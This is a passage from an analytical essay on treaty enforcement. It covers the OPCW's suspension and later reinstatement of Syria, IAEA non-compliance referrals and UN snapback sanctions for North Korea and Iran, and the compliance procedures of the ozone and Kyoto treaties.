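Syria's representative complained that only 87 of the 193 parties, or 45 percent, had voted for the suspension. It was still lawful, because the Conference requires two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and 85 percent of those were in favour. Another 34 states abstained and 57 took no part. If the Conference had used the Council's rule, which requires two thirds of all members, the decision would have needed 129 votes and failed. Russia and China argued that the OPCW should have kept to its habit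 of deciding by consensus. The United States replied that the Convention provides for a two-thirds vote because some decisions will be contested. This is a good answer, since consensus would have let Syria block its own suspension.

The objections to the evidence are stronger. Russia said the investigators had disregarded the chain of custody, the record of who handles a sample between the site and the laboratory. It also complained about the team's second report, on a chlorine attack at Saraqib in 2018, because nobody from the team had visited the town and half of the witnesses belonged to the White Helmets, a Syrian civil defence organisation. India also thought this report was inadequate, and Niger regretted the lack of access.

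The investigators could not visit freely because Syria would not cooperate. If a government could avoid being found responsible by keeping investigators out, every violator would do so. The comparison with Syria's own stockpile makes the sarin findings hard to explain away, but the team had to rely on other evidence for chlorine.

Syria also complained, in a statement in OPCW (2022), that the Fact-Finding Mission was quick to investigate the government and slow to investigate terrorist groups. By Norway's count in the 2021 debate, the two investigating bodies had attributed eight attacks to Syria and two to Islamic State, which is some evidence against a simple bias.

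Russia also called the attribution team illegitimate. The Convention doesn't mention such a team, and the Conference created it by an ordinary decision instead of an amendment. But the Convention requires the Conference to take the measures necessary to ensure compliance, which seems difficult to do without knowing who had broken the treaty.

Later discoveries confirmed the inspectors' view that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In May 2026 OPCW teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in Syria, and in June the new Syrian government amended the declaration to add facilities, materials and munitions. These finds don't prove who bombed Ltamenah, but they remove the best argument that Syria had no weapons left to use there.

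### What the suspension achieved

The suspension did not make Syria comply. Bashar al-Assad's government completed none of the three measures in the 43 months before a rebel offensive overthrew it on 8 December 2024. Four days later, Arias reminded the Council that Syria had still not declared its full programme (OPCW, 2024). Syria began to cooperate only under the new government, and nothing suggests that the suspension helped bring that government to power.

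A faster suspension would probably not have made much difference. The deterrence condition depends on the size of the penalty as well as the delay, and a government fighting for its survival had little reason to give up a military advantage to keep its vote in the Conference. Some states feared that the suspension would do harm. Niger warned that it might damage cooperation that was already difficult, and Mexico, which trusted the investigators, opposed excluding any party from negotiations. It is hard to tell whether the suspension did such harm, because Syria was obstructing the investigators well before 2021.

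The main argument for the suspension is that it sent a signal to other governments. France, which led the proposal, argued that a state cannot violate an international convention without consequences. If a treaty body had confirmed that a member carried out a sarin attack and still let it vote on chemical weapons policy, other governments might reasonably have concluded that the ban was optional. The United Kingdom called the decision "minimal and proportionate". The argument is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because nobody can count the attacks that such a signal prevents. The signal was also rather weak, since it came four years late and Syria lost very little.

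There is some evidence that Syria's new government valued the rights its predecessor had lost. When the OPCW restored them, the new foreign ministry welcomed the decision as a mark of international confidence, according to Al-Monitor's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026). This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that states want to be members in good standing. But the new leaders had promised to cooperate within weeks of taking power, and they also wanted larger rewards. The day before the restoration, the United States announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The suspension gave the new government a little extra encouragement to do what it already wanted to do, and apparently had no such effect on the government that carried out the attacks.

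The years of investigation were more useful than the suspension. Since 2014, inspectors had recorded 26 issues with Syria's declaration, and they had information about more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. When the new government opened the country, the inspectors knew where to go and what to ask. Most of their work was based on decisions from 2013 and 2016 and would have continued without the suspension.

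### How Syria got its rights back

Article XII does not say how much a state must do to get its rights back. In 2021 the Conference decided that Syria's rights would remain suspended until the director-general reported that Syria had completed all three measures in the 90-day request.

This test made sense for Assad's government, which knew what it was hiding, but suited his successors badly. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and his teams began work there in March. The Executive Council acknowledged in OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a decision of 8 October, that the new authorities had inherited a secret programme with poor records and few people who understood it, and that air strikes had hit some of the suspected sites. It encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued.

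On 28 November 2025, the Conference changed the test for restoring Syria's rights and privileges. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council decide on restoration "taking into account any progress made". The Conference added that the decision responded to Syria's specific circumstances and set no precedent.

By May 2026 OPCW teams had made real progress, visiting more than 20 sites, interviewing former weapons experts and receiving dozens of boxes of documents. But 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating. Poor security had forced OPCW staff to leave the country for some weeks. The twice-yearly airbase inspections that the Council had ordered in 2020 were still on hold until conditions were safe. Arias reported on 24 May that Syria had not completed any of the three measures.

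Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues were still open two weeks later. On 9 July 2026 the Council adopted by consensus a proposal from Qatar, with 66 co-sponsors, to restore all the suspended rights. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. The suspension had lasted a little over five years and would have continued under the 2021 test.

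The Council tied the restoration to further work. On the same day it approved a plan for verified destruction at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and agreements for inspecting the storage sites there and in Homs. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such verification for declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Syria still has special obligations. At the Conference in November, its delegation asked for a timetable to complete the inspections and end the remaining exceptional measures, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

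The change of test is easy to defend on the facts. Withholding the vote from a government that was opening its sites would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy without helping the inspectors. The new test is also arguably closer to Article XII, which requires a state only to "undertake" the necessary action.

The drawback is that a condition the Conference had written in strict terms turned out to be negotiable. Despite the disclaimer about precedent, a future violator could still cite the case and ask for its own rights back based on "any progress made". Other governments could reasonably reply that Assad's government got nothing from the change. That reply would be weaker against a government that stays in power, hands over part of its arsenal and promises the rest.

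## How do nuclear violations reach the Security Council, and what followed for North Korea and Iran?

The nuclear rules rely on the Security Council more heavily than the chemical weapons rules do, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 and inspects nuclear plants, has few penalties of its own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state that makes this promise also signs an agreement, called a safeguards agreement, to declare its nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons.

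The IAEA's governing board found both North Korea and Iran in breach of their safeguards agreements and reported them to the UN Security Council. North Korea still built a nuclear bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and since June 2025 inspectors have been able to verify very little of its nuclear activity.

### The steps in Article XII.C

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out the procedure. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not fully correct the violation "within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials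 and equipment.

Under Article XIX, the agency may also suspend the state's membership rights if the state has "persistently violated" its obligations. The Board must recommend the suspension, and the General Conference of all members must approve it by a two-thirds vote.

The Board's duty to report does not depend on a missed deadline or on the violation's severity. On paper, the Board also has little choice, because the Statute uses "shall" for each step up to the report, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out.

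In practice, every step involves discretion. Carlson (2022) notes in *IAEA safeguards* that inspectors have no agreed definition of non-compliance, and that the secretariat has settled some less serious cases of undeclared material without involving the Board. The Director General chooses how to describe what the inspectors found, and the Board then decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005 to 2008) had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities, and the Board considered the breaches very serious but made no finding of non-compliance against either. By 2022 it had reported only six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

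The Statute also sets no date for the report to the Security Council. According to the article *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take the later steps together or one after another. Carlson argues that the Board must report once it has made a finding, but nothing forces it to hurry. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) found that none of the cases had followed the prescribed procedure. He thought creative diplomacy handled them better than a rigid formula would. That may be right for a state willing to cooperate, but the same flexibility lets states friendly to a violator ask for more time.

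The standard of proof is more favourable to the inspectors. "Diversion" means the use of nuclear material for weapons, and inspectors are unlikely to observe it directly. The standard safeguards agreement therefore allows the Board to report a state when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", provided the state has had every reasonable opportunity to give reassurance. Carlson adds that refusing to cooperate is sufficient grounds by itself. A government cannot avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out, as Syria tried to do with the OPCW.

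The voting rule also makes it easier to reach a finding. The Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, whereas the OPCW Council's two-thirds rule would require 24 of the Board's 35 votes.

### North Korea: from the first discrepancies to the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992, according to a report to the United Nations by Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General (Blix 1993). Discrepancies between North Korea's declaration and the IAEA inspectors' findings suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium, a bomb material that reactors produce. Two sites seemed to hold nuclear waste that could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had actually separated. North Korea refused access to them, saying they were military.

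In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection, which resembles a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons rules except that the agency, not a rival government, requests it. North Korea refused again. The Board backed Blix on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, according to an IAEA fact sheet. The Council adopted a resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a paper on a United Nations website. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply, but imposed no penalty.

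The procedure had worked quickly up to this point, with the referral coming less than a year after safeguards began. The inspectors had also detected a discrepancy that North Korea evidently did not expect them to find. But North Korea had responded to the threat of a finding by threatening to leave the treaty, and the other governments wanted it to stay. It suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the Western view was that North Korea remained bound by its obligations, while North Korea claimed that it had already left and had only suspended the effect of leaving to talk to the United States.

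The talks nearly failed in 1994, when North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. In June the Board used one of its own penalties and stopped all technical assistance except medical aid. The penalty removed a small benefit and gave North Korea an occasion to leave the IAEA, which it did within days.

The United States then made its own deal with North Korea, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. The referral probably helped bring about the talks, but North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until construction of the first reactor was well advanced, so the inspection that Blix had requested never took place. The freeze still held for about eight years, which is more than the formal steps had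 achieved.

In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme and stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had served all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier. In February the Board again referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions on arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries.

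The Council's first sanctions came thirteen and a half years after the Board's finding. The Council tightened them after further tests between 2009 and 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons. The deterrence inequality leaves out this kind of irreversible gain.

### Iran: referral, sanctions and the deal of 2015

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5 percent, while a weapon needs about 90 percent. By late 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years.

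The Board could have found Iran in non-compliance then. It waited because France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were persuading Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral would probably have ended the talks. After Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, the Board made the finding on 24 September but did not set a date for reporting Iran to the Security Council. By the time it reported Iran on 4 February 2006, the diplomatic situation had changed much more than the facts of the case.

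The Council roughly followed the standard sequence with Iran. In July 2006 it gave Iran until the end of August to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed sanctions, which it tightened in 2007, 2008 and 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran still did not comply with most of the provisions. Questions about possible weapons research also remained open until 2015, despite a work plan that Iran and the IAEA agreed on in 2007.

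In July 2015 Iran and six powers (the E3, China, Russia and the United States) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent and gave inspectors more information, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions. The UN sanctions gave the powers something to offer in exchange, though they had not made Iran obey the Council. The American and European restrictions on oil and banking probably mattered more to Iran's economy, so it is hard to judge how much the UN sanctions contributed to the deal.

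The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, when Iran was still complying. From 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another, eventually enriching uranium to 60 percent. The agreement had an elaborate penalty for Iranian violations but no comparable one for an American withdrawal. Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, which exposed it to that penalty.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

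On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran* quotes the draft resolution, which cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The Board also stated that the matter fell within the Security Council's competence but did not yet report it to the Council, which left Iran some time to answer.

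Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The United States struck three of them on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. Israel can hardly have planned such a campaign overnight, so the finding is unlikely to have caused it. But the strikes ended any chance that Iran would respond to the Board.

Inspectors lost access for two reasons. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, according to the chronology in a November 2026 agency report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

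### How snapback works

The negotiators of the 2015 deal prepared a penalty for an Iranian violation called snapback, the automatic return of earlier UN sanctions. In Resolution 2231 of 20 July 2015, the Security Council endorsed the deal and provided for the end of those sanctions. The resolution included snapback because the Western powers expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions.

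A party to the deal starts the process by notifying the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council adopts no such resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions apply again as they did before the deal.

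A veto cannot stop sanctions from returning under snapback. Governments that want sanctions normally need a resolution to impose them, but under Resolution 2231 the accused state's supporters need one to keep them lifted. If Russia vetoed that resolution, it would only help bring the sanctions back. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto it to make sure they return.

The design avoids deadlock, but it also lets a single participant restore the sanctions because it believes a violation has occurred, provided that it or an ally has a veto. The sanctions return even if a majority of the Council doubts the accusation. No fact-finding body has to confirm the violation, so the Board's finding of June 2025 was not legally necessary for what came next.

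The E3 gave their notification on 28 August 2025. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that they offered to extend the snapback mechanism if Iran resumed negotiations, complied with its safeguards obligations and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. Snapback was due to expire on 18 October. When a penalty has an expiry date, its holders must use it by then or lose it, even if waiting a few months might serve them better.

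On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had veto power.

Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for diplomacy. On 26 September, again only four Council members voted for the proposal. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day, which was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so some accounts give the date as the 27th and others as the 28th.

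CFR's *Sanctions Snapback on Iran* (2025) lists the main penalties as an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and authority to inspect Iranian cargo. The old resolutions also prohibited enrichment and restricted Iran's missile work. Iran's currency fell to a record low, but the UN measures can account for only part of that damage, since inflation was already above 40 percent and the United States had reimposed its own sanctions in 2018.

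Accounts of the last-minute bargaining differ. The E3 said Iran had not engaged seriously. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his government had agreed to inspections and talks but had rejected an American demand to give up all its highly enriched uranium in exchange for a three-month delay in the return of UN sanctions. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, claimed that France had been close to an agreement but could not get American approval (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). If the Iranian accounts are accurate, the threat of sanctions had won some concessions from Iran, but France and the United States could not agree on what would be enough.

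Snapback may also have ended a chance to restart inspections. On 9 September Araghchi and Grossi had agreed in Cairo on procedures for this. After the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend the arrangement, and on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran, Iran declared it over. The Europeans had complained that the Cairo text set no timetable for visits to the bombed sites, so the chance may have been smaller than it looked.

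### Did the sanctions legally return?

Iran, Russia and China say that snapback did not restore the UN sanctions. Iran's deputy ambassador to the United Nations argued this in a 2026 speech, which the Iranian newspaper Kayhan printed in Persian. He said that the E3 had no standing to use snapback because they had broken their own commitments under the deal. He also said that the Council had never agreed that their notification was valid, and that its failure to act in September 2025 could not make an invalid procedure lawful. In any case, he argued, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended with it.

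Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification by a participant in the deal. France added that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019 and had exceeded every limit in the deal. Both claims fit the record well. The E3 stayed in the deal after the United States left, and the resolution's test is what the notifying state believes.

Iran's argument about standing is still the best of its three. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback, and most Council members, including the E3, answered that it was no longer a participant. Iran applies much the same reasoning to states that stayed in the deal on paper but, in its view, did not deliver the promised benefits. But the United States had formally announced its exit, whereas a state that fails to perform some of its obligations can remain a party, as Iran itself did.

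The argument about the Council's inaction is weaker, because the sanctions return if the Council does not act. The expiry argument depends on the other two, because if the old resolutions returned in September, the October expiry could not remove them.

No court has settled the dispute, so each government acts on its own view. In November 2025 the British ambassador to the IAEA, speaking for the E3 and the United States, treated all six earlier resolutions as back in force (Kitsell 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*). China and Russia can continue trading with Iran on the assumption that they are not.

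On 17 September 2026 Russia and China used their vetoes at the implementation stage, blocking a resolution to renew the panel of experts that monitors the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The American ambassador argued that the UN's website lists the sanctions as active. He proposed an independent panel outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a panel can publish what it learns, but states that deny the sanctions exist are unlikely to cooperate with it.

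The architects of snapback had protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto. They had not protected everything that the sanctions need afterwards.

### The referral of September 2026

The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, 454 days after its finding. By then Iran and the United States were at war again. The United States and Israel had launched large-scale strikes on 28 February, and a memorandum of understanding in June had not led to a lasting settlement.

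That June, Iran was also bargaining over inspections that its safeguards agreement already obliged it to allow. On 10 June the Board demanded access and an account of Iran's enriched uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026)). Two weeks later Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the interim deal between the two countries. Iran answered that they could come only after a final deal (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)).

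The September resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. The 23 votes in favor were one short of what the OPCW's rule would require. Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the original finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating for years before the war. The dispute over the bombed facilities was a newer, additional issue.

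The gaps between the steps have varied enormously. In the table, the last column counts from the Board's finding.

| Case | Finding of non-compliance | Report to the Security Council | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | Same resolution | October 2006, after about 13½ years |
| Iran, first round | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006, after 133 days | December 2006, after 15 months |
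| Iran, second round | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026, after 454 days | 28 September 2025, after 108 days, through snapback |

In Iran's second round, the penalty came almost a year before the referral. In the Western view, the Council's old demands and sanctions were already back in force when the IAEA Board voted, so the referral could add little except a formal record and another chance for debate. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called Council action unlikely because Russia and China had joined Iran in declaring that the referral had no legal basis.

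The Council met on the referral on 27 October 2026. Russia and China objected, but the decision to hold a meeting is procedural, so no member can veto it. Iran's state news agency, in a report carried by Kayhan, said 11 members voted for the meeting, 2 voted against and 2 abstained. Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports that Russia rejected the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy. A referral can therefore bring a case before the Council even when Russia and China object, but either could veto new sanctions.

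### What the inspectors lost

Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since the strikes. Davenport reported in 2025 that Iran had probably moved it to tunnels at Esfahan before the strikes blocked their entrance.

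In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The agency's finding is a sound legal basis for the Board's referral because it closely matches the test in the standard safeguards agreement, but it is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

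Iran argues that compliance is "materially impossible" while it is under attack. Its ambassador has also asked whether inspectors' information could help the United States and Israel choose targets. These objections are serious because the bombing led the IAEA to withdraw its staff, and a government at war has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is.

The safeguards rules already allow for such difficulties. Carlson describes a clause for unusual circumstances that limit access, which requires the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. As of 2022, nobody had used it. In his view, a state that makes no good-faith effort to find an alternative is refusing to cooperate. Iran could have offered written reports, or visits to sites that had not been attacked. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says Iran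 allowed visits to several such sites until late 2025. If so, Iran ended the visits before the war of February 2026 began, which weakens the safety argument for those sites.

In the agency's latest proposal, made in the November report, Grossi only encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical measures that would allow inspectors to return. Iran's ambassador told the Board that his government would judge each request separately. He also claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend safeguards altogether but said it had not yet used it (Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation went further, saying that the IAEA could not demand access unless it first condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*. Grossi had already told the Board in 2025 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate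 international law, but the Board has not condemned the strikes.

Years of resolutions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium, but by September 2025 it no longer appeared to be doing so, because military strikes had damaged its plants. The strikes did not remove its stockpile, however. They also ended the inspections that had shown where the stockpile was, and gave Iran a plausible reason to refuse new ones. The Board's remaining steps all depend on the state wanting something the agency can offer, such as technical assistance or a clean report, and a government that expects more bombing has little use for either.

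## What do the ozone, climate and wildlife treaties show about deadlines and suspended trade?

The chemical and nuclear cases are few, and most involved governments with strong reasons to resist. Only one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has had its rights suspended since 1997. Environmental treaties have used deadlines and suspensions far more often. UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists 12 cases taken up by the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement body, and the wildlife-trade convention had 66 trade suspensions in force in January 2018.

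Countries that violate these treaties have less to gain, however. A country that keeps making a banned refrigerant earns some money, and one that keeps poor records of its emissions may gain nothing. A deadline that works on such a country may not work on a government that wants a weapon. The treaties' failures apply more readily to agreements on dangerous technologies, except for those caused by a lack of money or staff.

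### The ozone treaty's committee and its list of measures

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that industry used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Its negotiators ran out of time to decide what should happen to violators. The parties adopted an interim procedure for handling violations in 1990 and a fuller one in 1992 (Victor 1996, *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*).

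Under the revised text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can start in three ways. Another party can complain in writing, with supporting information. The treaty's Secretariat can notice a possible breach while preparing its reports. A state can also report itself if it has made "best, bona fide efforts" and still cannot comply.

When one party complains about another, the Secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint, and the accused state has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it. After six months at most, the papers go to the Implementation Committee whether or not the state has replied. The Committee, made up of ten states elected by the parties for two years, normally meets twice a year. It looks for the facts and causes and recommends a response, but a state involved in the case cannot help to write the recommendation. The Meeting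 of the Parties, which is held once a year, then decides, so a decision can easily take a year.

In 1992 the parties adopted a list of possible responses (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex V*). It has three entries: assistance, such as money, training and technology; cautions; and suspension of specific rights and privileges, including those concerning trade, production, consumption and funding. Victor wrote in 1996 that the list "appears to have had no effect on the behavior of Parties".

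A smaller, more practical measure did have an effect, which was inviting governments to explain themselves at a meeting. In the early 1990s the most common violation was a failure to report baseline data, the figures for a reference year against which the treaty measures later cuts. The Committee invited nine persistent offenders in 1993. Six came, and five countries brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting. The next year it invited seven, of whom five came and three had recently reported. The embarrassment of having to appear on a fixed date was apparently enough to make a government report if it could find the numbers fairly easily.

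Funding influenced some of the rest. Richer countries pay developing countries' extra compliance costs through the Protocol's Multilateral Fund. In 1994 the parties decided to cut off support to countries that failed to report baseline data. Victor found that they had threatened only Mauritania with this, and that it supplied the data almost at once. No such condition applied to annual data, and in 1995 about half of the parties had not yet reported for 1993. The comparison slightly overstates the threat's effect, because the Fund was also paying countries to collect their baseline data.

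The treaty's harshest measure restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with any non-party that cannot show it meets the treaty's standards. Victor attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the threat of these restrictions and to the Fund. But many of these countries joined without knowing how they would comply, and the treaty did not allow reservations, so they resisted giving the Committee stronger powers. Victor also warns that withdrawing the Fund's money too readily could drive countries to produce CFCs outside the treaty.

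### Russia and its neighbours

The first formal cases came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine said they would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending nearly all use of CFCs. Led by Russia, they asked the Meeting of the Parties for five more years. The Meeting sent the request to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as five separate admissions of non-compliance. Poland and Bulgaria seemed likely to comply without special treatment. The Committee told the other three to submit plans for returning to compliance and judged the first versions inadequate.

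These countries did not count as developing countries under the Protocol, so they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, would pay to convert their factories, but only if the Committee approved their plans and remained satisfied with their progress. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, even for estimates, but supplied the data once the Committee refused to approve its plan without them.

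Trade was harder to settle. Russia was the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union and hoped to earn hard currency by selling recycled CFCs abroad. The Committee proposed that Belarus, Russia and Ukraine stop exporting. Belarus and Ukraine, which produced none, agreed. The final decision stopped other former Soviet republics from re-exporting Russian CFCs but left it unclear whether Russia could sell directly to developing countries. Russia still objected, the only party to do so, and the Meeting adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway. Victor thought that, on a strict reading, this was the first substantial trade sanction under the Protocol. He expected other countries' import controls to matter more than Russia's lax export controls.

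Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, after foreign donors helped pay to close the plants. It got roughly the five years it had asked for, but as a supervised violator rather than a country with an exemption. This legal status was useful in practice because each payment gave the Committee a chance to check Russia's progress.

### CFC-11: a violation that the reports did not show

The procedure depended on figures that governments supplied about themselves. In 1996 Victor noted that the Committee had paid little attention to the quality of the data, and that many observers privately doubted Russia's. Two decades later, air measurements showed that official figures could be very inaccurate.

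CFC-11 is a gas that was once commonly used to make insulating foam. The treaty required all parties to stop producing it by 2010, apart from minor exemptions, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The gas stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, so its concentration should fall slowly and predictably once production ends. If the fall slows, somebody is probably releasing more.

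In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25 percent. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the rise, so they suspected unreported new production.

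Stations in remote places can measure the world's total emissions but cannot identify the country responsible. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined wind models with readings from stations in South Korea and Japan that receive air from the Chinese mainland. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes (plus or minus 3,000) more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rest of the global rise remained unexplained, partly because much of the world is too far from any suitable station.

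China stepped up inspections and closed some illegal producers. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka and colleagues, 2021) reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (give or take 6,000) from 2018 to 2019, to about their average for 2008–2012. A companion paper by Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level.

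The parties never formally found China in non-compliance, and they suspended none of its rights. Publicity and Chinese law enforcement are the most likely explanation for the fall in emissions, since the timing fits and no other cause of that size is known. The producers appear to have been private companies breaking Chinese law, so the government had little reason to protect them once scientists had exposed the problem. A government that had ordered the production itself would have been harder to embarrass. The emissions had continued for about six years before anyone published evidence of them, and a treaty deadline cannot start until someone knows about the violation.

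### Kyoto's two branches

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries in 2008–2012, the first commitment period. Each country received an allowance in units of one tonne. If it kept proper records, it could buy more units from other countries or sell any it did not need.

Kyoto relied less on governments to accuse one another. Teams of independent experts reviewed each industrial country's reports and listed any problem the country did not resolve as a "question of implementation", which the secretariat then passed to a Compliance Committee. Governments could also raise questions about themselves or others, but the cases against individual countries started with the experts, so no government had to risk a diplomatic quarrel. By contrast, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons regime by 2021.

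The UN climate convention's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2005) divides the protocol's compliance committee into two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gives advice, arranges help and warns countries that seem likely to miss their targets. The enforcement branch decides whether an industrial country has broken the rules on emission targets, reporting or trading, and applies penalties that the text largely fixes in advance. Its members must have legal experience and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs three quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrial countries and a majority of the rest.

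The procedure has a deadline for each stage, and a faster version for disputes about the right to trade.

| Stage | Ordinary procedure | Faster procedure |
|---|---|---|
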